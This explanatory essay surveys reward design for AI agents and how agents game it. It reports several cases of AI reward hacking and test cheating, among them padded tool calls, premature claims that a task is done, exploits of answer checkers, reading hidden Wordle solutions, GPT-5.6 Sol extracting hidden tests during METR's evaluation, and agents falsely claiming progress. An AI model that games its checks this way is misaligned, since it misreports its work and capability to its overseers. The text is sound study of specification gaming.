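Many language models now work as agents that call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, read the result and decide what to do next. Each turn is a time step. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that earn points only for the outcome, agents that also earn intermediate points but receive them all at the end, and agents that receive points turn by turn. Delivering the intermediate points at the end instead of turn by turn doesn't change the undiscounted total, so an agent that inflates them raises its score just as much.

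A designer who wants an agent to use its tools may simply pay for each call. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for success and loses 1 for failure, and its reward for tool use is

min(1, 0.1 · number of turns with a valid tool call)

The cap is meant to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls. It keeps the total for a failed run with ten calls (0) below the total for a successful run with none (1). Up to the cap, though, the formula still rewards unnecessary calls. If two calls are enough to succeed, the model scores 1.2 points by stopping there and 2 points by making eight more.

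Rewarding the quality of each turn can have the same result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned points from a judge for each turn as well as for the finished video. The judge's scores encouraged useful habits at first, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After the 30th update, the turn scores continued to rise while the outcome score fell. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never delivered a video. Overall, 44.1% of its runs were cut off at the limit, compared with 0.3% when it was rewarded only for the outcome. Lowering the weight of the turn scores as training went on reduced the problem and kept the good habits.

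A model can learn to make many extra tool calls even when they add nothing to its score. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a model to answer chemistry questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. In one version, the score was recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made with the right arguments. The model trained on this score made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of runs, it used up its turns without giving an answer. Each additional call had some chance of being a necessary one and carried no penalty, and running out of turns didn't lower the score because the score ignored the final answer.

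The fix was to include precision, the share of the model's calls that were necessary. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A model that makes 18 calls, including all three that it needs, has a recall of 1, a precision of one sixth and an F1 score of about 0.29. With scores of this kind, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished with an answer. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies the same incentive in recall but instead penalises calls beyond a budget. With its standard settings, a model can make six calls on a task that needs four before any penalty applies.

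A badly chosen penalty on tool calls can discourage a model from using tools at all. An early score for *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images, gave full marks for tool use to answers that called no tools, and the model stopped calling them. The revised score gave no marks for zero calls, full marks for one call, and fewer marks as the number of calls rose above one.

Another fix is to reward intermediate work only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) does this for an agent that searches for evidence before judging a long answer. The agent searched too much when it was rewarded for searching regardless of the result, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that learned step scores helped agents, and argues that an agent's credit should depend on final success. But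 a right answer doesn't show that the agent's tool calls contributed to it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that made correctly formatted calls and reached correct answers, although their reasoning didn't depend on what the tools returned.

Step scores also don't always change behaviour as designers hope. In a system where two models took turns reasoning, one often contributed nothing or copied the other. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding a step grader's score to every turn didn't stop this. The paper attributes the failure to reward hacking, but that explanation is less well supported than the failure itself.

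### Gaming a single score at the end

One possible response to these failures is to score only the finished task. *MUA-RL* (2025) does this for agents that talk with users. An agent earns 1 point for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, so well-formed tool calls earn nothing by themselves. Padding no longer raises the total, but the score now depends entirely on the final check, which models also game.

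*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that learned to navigate phone and computer screens and had to end each task by declaring it complete. Most of its score depended on the last turn. The agent began to declare tasks complete too early, and its runs became much shorter as its reward rose. In *ScalePRM*, a model rewarded only for the outcome failed to solve its assigned problem, then added a different problem with a finished solution. The grader judged the whole text and gave it full marks.

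Exact checks of the final answer can also fail. In one run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on verified answers and step scores, with the step scores weighted double. At training step 361, the answer checker began accepting some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed at step 365. Giving these answers no points hardly helped, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

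Current models also exploit such checks when they are being tested rather than trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models a series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden where they could find it. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all read the hidden solution in some runs, often only after several games. Once a model had done this, it almost always did it again in later games. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did it in this set-up. A win is worth the same however many turns it takes, so adding up scores for individual turns can't explain why models used the hidden solution.

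In a post of 26 June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test used to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

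METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depends heavily on how the cheating counts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
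| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust measurements, and says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR also doesn't identify in the post which training scores produced the behaviour. Sums over steps may have played some part in training, but the tests gave no points for extra steps, and the model gained by getting past the check at the end.

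A better judge may not close this gap if it sees only what the agent has written. In a preliminary draft, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise a product and measured each version with simulated users that the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A strong judge read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the rounds it accepted had made the product worse. On a second task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success, the same judge accepted no false claims of progress. The experiment is a small pilot with one agent, but it held that agent and its tools fixed and varied only what the evaluator could see.

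## Alternatives to adding up, and how each can be gamed

When scores are summed over time steps, an agent can make up for poor work by doing more of it. It can score higher by writing many empty reasoning steps than by giving a correct answer, or by collecting the same dirt repeatedly than by leaving the floor clean. A designer can combine the step scores in other ways, such as counting only the last or only the lowest. These rules remove some of the loops that a sum rewards, but they leave the agent other ways to score well without doing the task.

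### The cleaning robot under six rules

Write xₜ for the number of clean patches at the end of step t, N for the number of collections in the whole run, and T for the last step, which is step 100. Six simple rules are:

- final state: x_T
- best moment: the largest xₜ
- worst moment: the smallest xₜ
- average: (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/T
- capped total: N or 5, whichever is smaller
- set point: −|N − 5|, which deducts a point for each collection above or below five

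The floor is still fully dirty after the first step, so every run scores zero at its worst moment. The table therefore counts the worst moment only from step 10, when a robot that cleans promptly has finished.

| Policy | Final state | Best moment | Worst moment from step 10 | Average | Capped total | Set point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 0 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 5 | −45 |
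| Recycle one patch throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | −45 |
| Recycle one patch until the fifth collection, then stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 0 |
| Wait 90 steps, then clean | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 |

None of the rules ranks a bad policy above the robot that cleans and stops, but most of them let a bad policy tie with it. When only the final state or the best moment is scored, a robot that loops and one that idles for 90 steps both get the same score as the robot that cleans and stops. The capped total gives all five robots the maximum score.

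### The final state, and repeating for certainty

If only the final state counts, the robot gains nothing from a loop, but it also gains nothing from keeping the floor clean during the run. It can leave all the dirt until just before the inspection. Learning is also slow, because the robot gets only one score per run. The computation is no harder than adding up scores from every step, since this rule is a sum in which every score except the last is zero.

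A single reward at the end can still give an agent a reason to repeat an action, as Stuart Armstrong's block-pushing model shows. A robot moves on a grid with six blocks and a hole that can hold all of them. The designer wants one block in the hole, so the robot earns at most 1 point, which it gets if a block is there when the task ends. It also loses a tiny amount ε for each step. But the environment is noisy, and each block in the hole registers with a probability of only 0.99.

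If the blocks register independently, k blocks earn the point with probability

1 − 0.01ᵏ

Pushing one block into the hole gives 0.99, two give 0.9999 and six give 1 − 10⁻¹². If the penalty for each step is small enough, the robot therefore pushes in all six, even though it can't earn more than one point.

The step cost determines how many blocks the robot pushes. Suppose each extra block takes ten steps. The second block raises the expected score by 0.0099, so a cost of 0.001 per step is just enough to stop the robot after one block. At 0.0001 per step, it pushes two. It pushes all six only if the cost is below about 10⁻¹¹ per step. A planning program that computes probabilities would act on such a small gain, but a robot that learns by trial and error would have trouble detecting it, because the sixth block changes the outcome in only about one run in ten billion.

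The result also depends on what the robot can observe and how the sensor fails. If the robot could see whether the first block had registered, it would need a second block in only 1% of runs. If a broken sensor missed every block, extra blocks would add nothing. The designer could also deduct 0.01 points for each block after the first, which would outweigh the gain from the second. As with the penalty for dumping dirt, the designer would have to anticipate the problem.

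### The best or the worst moment

Some tasks depend on the best or worst outcome. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of drug discovery, where a chemist wants the single most effective compound and the failures matter little. For self-driving cars, they suggest scoring the worst outcome.

Under the best-moment rule, a robot that has cleaned the floor by step 10 can dump all the dirt back and keep its 5 points. The rule also rewards gambling. Suppose one cleaning method always leaves three patches clean, while another leaves five or none with equal probability. The gamble averages only 2.5 patches per attempt, but the better of two attempts averages 3.75, so a robot maximizing its score would choose the gamble.

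The worst-moment rule makes an agent cautious only until something goes wrong. Once a robot that loses points for damage has broken the most valuable vase in the house, breaking the cheaper ones can't lower its score. The rule also gives no credit for improving anything other than the worst moment. For instance, when Cheng and colleagues trained language models on the lowest step score instead of the sum, the models could no longer gain by padding, but they learned to give very short answers.

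When the score is the worst moment, discounting can make later steps count as worse even if nothing has changed. The discounted rule takes the smallest of r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has five clean patches at every one of 100 steps gets its lowest value, 5 × 0.99⁹⁹ or about 1.85, on the last step. It could raise its score by ending the run early, although the floor was never dirty.

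Tang and colleagues compared several rules on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently, with four random seeds for each rule. Under the usual discounted sum, the craft learned a smooth descent that used little fuel. Under the discounted best moment, it used its engines aggressively and sometimes failed to slow down, which made hard landings more likely. Under the undiscounted worst moment, it came down cautiously and crashed less often.

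Under a fourth rule, the discounted sum minus the variance of the scores, the craft stayed in the air until the run ended. Landing brings a large positive score and crashing a large negative one. Either raises the variance, and the craft could avoid both by staying in the air. A designer who chose this rule to get steady flight would get it, but the craft would not land.

### The long-run average

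For a run without an end, the average is the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T grows. It weights late steps as heavily as early ones, so it needs no discount factor. It also ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. A robot that idles for a million steps and then cleans the floor has a long-run average of 5 clean patches, the same as one that cleans immediately.

Averaging doesn't fix a bad per-step score. Under the event score of +1 per collection, the robot that stops averages 0 in the long run, and the robot that loops averages 0.5. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, the agent was also maximising an average when it waited in a state that was only a means to the goal instead of going on to the goal.

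Averaging the score over time steps can remove the incentive to wait when the agent controls the length of the run. In the earlier example, waiting earned 0.2 points per step, and finishing earned 10 points and ended the run. Finishing on the first step gives an average of 10 points per step. Waiting for 99 steps and then finishing gives (19.8 + 10)/100, or about 0.3.

But the average can also make an agent quit too soon. Suppose the robot starts in a clean room, and dust begins to arrive at step 11. Even if the robot removes the dust promptly, each new patch lowers its average below 5, so it does best to end the run at step 10. Under the sum, it would keep going, because a floor with four clean patches still earns 4 points per step.

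### Caps and set points

A capped total increases with each event up to a limit and then stops increasing. The cap limits the gain from looping, but doesn't determine which events are used to reach it. The robot in the fourth row of the table collects the same patch five times, at steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It reaches the cap at the same step as the robot that cleans the whole floor, but leaves four patches dirty.

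A cap on the state score has a different weakness. If the designer stops counting at 400 points, the prompt robot reaches the cap at step 85 and could then put all the dirt back without affecting its score.

Armstrong's problem also occurs under a cap. Suppose each collection registers with probability 0.99 and the robot can't see the count. After five collections, the expected capped total is 4.95. Dumping a patch and collecting it again raises the expected total to about 4.9985, so the robot makes a sixth collection unless doing so loses it more than about 0.05 points.

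A set point removes this incentive by penalizing too many events as much as too few. With the same unreliable counter, five collections lead to an expected deduction of 0.05 points, and a sixth raises it to about 0.94, so the robot stops at five. Collecting one patch five times still scores the same as collecting five different patches, because both give a count of five.

Set points are more common for quantities that go up and down, such as temperature. The score at each step is then

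−|x − x*| or −(x − x*)²

where x is the current level and x* the target. Designers often add a tolerance band around the target in which the agent loses nothing. These are ordinary per-step scores, so the designer can still add them up and use the Bellman equation. What changes is the score, and with it the agent's reason to increase x without limit.

The choice between the two formulas matters when an agent has several targets. Suppose one room is 10 degrees too warm and another is exactly right. The absolute formula gives a penalty of 10 points, the same as for two rooms that are each 5 degrees too warm. The squared formula gives a penalty of 100 points in the first case and only 50 in the second, so the agent has a reason to spread the error across the rooms.

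Neither formula ever gives a positive score, so an agent that can end its run early may do so to avoid further deductions, like the robot that drove down the stairs. A set point removes the incentive to push a measurement past its target, but it doesn't restrict how the agent keeps the measurement there. For example, a heating program can reach its target by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

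### Which rules still allow step-by-step solution

Adding up scores became popular partly because a computer can calculate the total by working backwards through a run one step at a time. Tang and colleagues show that many other ways of combining scores can be calculated similarly. The computer keeps one or more numbers that summarise the later steps, updates them with each earlier score, and converts them into a single value at the end.

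| Rule | Numbers carried back | Update with an earlier score r | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s | r + γs | s |
| Discounted best moment | m | larger of r and γm | m |
| Discounted worst moment | m | smaller of r and γm | m |
| Average | length n, sum s | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | length n, sum s, sum of squares q | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

If ▷ stands for the update and τ(s) for the numbers carried in state s, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy in a world without chance becomes

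τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′)

For the sum, the update is r + γV(s′). The average can be computed by working backward from the last score while tracking the length and the sum. For the scores 2, 5 and 3, the length and sum are 1 and 3 at the last score, 2 and 8 after including the 5, and 3 and 10 after including the 2, so the average is 10/3.

This equation evaluates a policy. Finding the best policy step by step also requires that putting the same score before two futures never reverses their ranking. The sum and the two extremes meet this condition, but the average can violate it when the futures differ in length. Suppose one future is a single step worth 4 points and another is four steps worth 3.5 points each. The first has the higher average. If a step worth 0 is added before each, the averages become 2 and 2.8, so the second is now better. An agent that maximises the average of a whole run therefore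 has to remember its total score so far and how many steps it has taken.

Chance causes another difficulty, because a program that averages future scores before taking the maximum can underestimate the average best score of a run. Suppose the current score is 3, and the best score still to come is 5 or 0 with equal probability. The best score of the run will be 5 or 3, which averages 4. A program that first averages the future scores to 2.5 and then compares that with 3 gets 3, so it would reject this run for one whose best score is certain to be 3.5. According to Tang and colleagues, an early 2006 method for maximising the best score made this mistake.

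Later researchers avoided it by adding variables to the state. An agent can also track the whole probability distribution of the carried numbers, but learning may then converge less reliably than it does for an expected sum. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of this problem to future work.

Their best evidence for a practical benefit comes from investment. They trained a program to choose a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return that penalises volatility. It achieved a ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for the two other methods they tested. Results varied widely over the five random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.79 and 1.22, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

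### Rules that remember what has happened

A designer can write down which runs count as successes instead of choosing another way to combine numbers. Linear temporal logic is a language for doing this. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the floor is clean", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The objective is then the probability that the run satisfies the formula.

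Small differences in a formula can decide whether a loop is acceptable. In a run that never ends, "eventually, the floor is clean" is true of both the robot that stops and the robot that loops. So is "always, eventually, the floor is clean", which means that at every point in the run, the floor will be clean at some later point. Only "eventually, always, the floor is clean" excludes the loop, because it requires the floor to stay clean forever from some point on.

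An agent can game these formulas too. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot can put off cleaning for a year and still satisfy the formula. "Whenever the robot picks up dirt, it eventually takes the dirt to the bin" is true of a robot that never picks up any. If a formula forbids broken vases, the agent has no reason to protect the rest once one breaks, because the run has already failed. Since the objective is the probability of satisfying the formula, the agent may also repeat its work to make success more certain, as Armstrong's robot did.

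Some formulas are also hard to learn from experience. For example, no finite part of an endless run can show whether the floor will stay clean for ever. Runs of limited length don't have this problem, and software can translate a formula into a small automaton that tracks how much of the task remains.

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also gives out a score. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, by Camacho, Varley and colleagues, describes a version in which detectors check which simple statements are true after each action. The results determine which new state u′ the machine moves to from its current state u, and the agent earns a score that depends on u and u′.

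The rule "pay only for the first collection" needs a machine with two states for each patch:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet collected | The robot collects the patch | Collected | 1 |
| Not yet collected | Anything else | Not yet collected | 0 |
| Collected | Anything, including another collection | Collected | 0 |

With five such machines, the robot that cleans and stops and the robot that cleans and then loops each earn 5 points. The robot that recycles a single patch earns 1 point instead of 50. Together, the machines expand the state to include which patches the robot has already collected.

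This machine never takes a point away, so the robot can put all the dirt back after earning its 5 points. It also never gives a second point for the same patch, so the robot has no reason to remove dust that later comes in through the window. The designer could add a transition from "collected" back to "not yet collected" that subtracts 1 point whenever the patch becomes dirty. The machine would then give the net-change score, under which loops gain nothing. The machine also depends on detectors that can tell an old patch from a new one, much like the picture memory that rewarded Whidden's agent for watching moving water. If the robot can drop dirt somewhere that counts as a sixth patch, it can earn a sixth point.

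The agent also needs to know which state the machine is in, because the same action may earn a point now and nothing later. Camacho and colleagues tested how much this information helps by training a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. Their machines gave each state the potential γᵈ, where d is the number of moves left to reach the goal. At γ = 0.7, picking up the block in a two-block task earns zero points and putting it back on the table loses about 0.36, so repeating the two actions loses points.

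Agents that received these scores without the machine's state didn't learn the two-block task well, although the camera images contained the necessary information. Agents that also received the state did much better, and in longer tasks they learned good policies in about a sixth of the training steps. These gains depended on hand-written detectors for facts such as whether the gripper was holding a block, and a real robot's detectors would make more mistakes.

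### Penalties for side effects

None of these rules protects things that the designer forgot to mention. A general penalty for side effects tries to do so by charging the agent for changes to the world. At each step the agent earns

rₜ − β · dₜ

where dₜ measures how far the world is from some baseline and β sets the price. A natural baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start of the run. The agent then isn't to blame for rain or for other people's actions, because those happen in the baseline too.

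But a penalty for changing the world also penalizes completing the task. Suppose the robot earns 1 point the first time it collects each patch and loses 0.1 points per step for each patch that differs from the baseline, in which all five stay dirty. Over 100 steps, a robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 5 points and loses 47.5. A robot that collects each patch and puts the dirt back on the next step is penalized for only one step per patch. It scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points, the highest possible return, and leaves the floor as dirty as it began.

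Researchers call this offsetting. Victoria Krakovna and co-authors illustrate it with a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Once the vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again and the deductions stop.

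One fix is to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent isn't penalized for leaving it there, but it is penalized for putting it back. In the cleaning example, the robot now loses 0.1 points for each patch it collects and another 0.1 for each patch it dumps. It earns 4.5 points if it cleans and stops, and 4 if it then returns all the dirt.

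This baseline has the opposite weakness, because it treats earlier damage as normal. Suppose the robot opens a window and dust blows in for the rest of the day. The robot is penalized when it opens the window but not on later steps, because by then the dust would come in even if the robot did nothing. If the comparison extends far enough ahead to count the dust at the start, the robot is penalized for opening the window, but then it is also penalized for closing it. Closing the window and returning the vase to the belt both reverse something the robot did. To encourage the first and discourage the second, the designer has to specify which changes are part of the task, and the penalty was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

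### Can language models hold a set point?

A set point helps only if the agent acts on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do so in simple text simulations. In one, the model reads an internal level, such as how well fed an imaginary agent is, and replies with a number of units to consume. The target is 100, with a tolerance band around it, and random changes push the level up or down at each step. Consuming can only raise the level, so the model has to wait when the level is too high. The model receives a score after every reply.

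Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps each. Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels, A and B, both sometimes drove one level far above its target, often after many steps of good control. The table shows three GPT-4o mini trials that the researchers selected as examples.

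| Trial | Step at which the marked drift began | A above target at step 100 | B above target at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 3 | 131 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 227 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 10,978 |

In trial 6, the model began raising its consumption of B by 5 units at a time at step 31. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, even though B was already more than 10,000 above its target. It kept A within about 10 of the target during the same period, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

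In another simulation, the models could collect up to 10 units per step, split between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource earned less as that resource's total grew. The best strategy was to keep the two totals similar. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A plain sum would give this result 1,230 points, the same as two equal totals of 615. Adding the logarithms of the two totals instead would give the uneven result about 12.0 and the even one about 12.8. Telling the models to balance the resources improved their results but didn't prevent every failure.

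Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer only hypotheses for the drift. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent replies, which remain in the text they read at each step. They may also fall back on maximising because their training used scores without an upper limit, or added up separate goals at fixed rates. The experiments don't separate these causes. Running the same trials without the earlier replies would test the copying hypothesis, since the models didn't need that history for the task.

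The score followed an inverted U around each target, so overshooting didn't earn more, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't describe it as true specification gaming. But the instructions mentioned rewards for actions as well as for levels, which may have encouraged the models to consume. A cleaner test would base the reward only on distance from the target.

How often the models failed is also unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples instead of failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, that some trials succeeded to the end and that models usually didn't recover once they had begun to drift. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, since failures start at different steps and can affect either level. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could also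 have reported the number of failed trials without hiding the pattern.

Newer agents seem better at keeping to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave recent models the task of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. They largely kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. This fits the idea that models copy patterns from earlier steps. However, because the goal was to maximise profits, the experiment doesn't test whether the same models could hold a set point.

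*SimulCost* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models know when to stop. Models chose settings for physics simulations and were told that every attempt added to the cost. Experts who read the records found that some models reached an acceptable solution early but kept searching for the best one, and others chose far finer settings than the task needed. But some models stopped too soon, accepting the first solution that converged despite warning signs in the results. The models therefore misjudged what was good enough in both directions.
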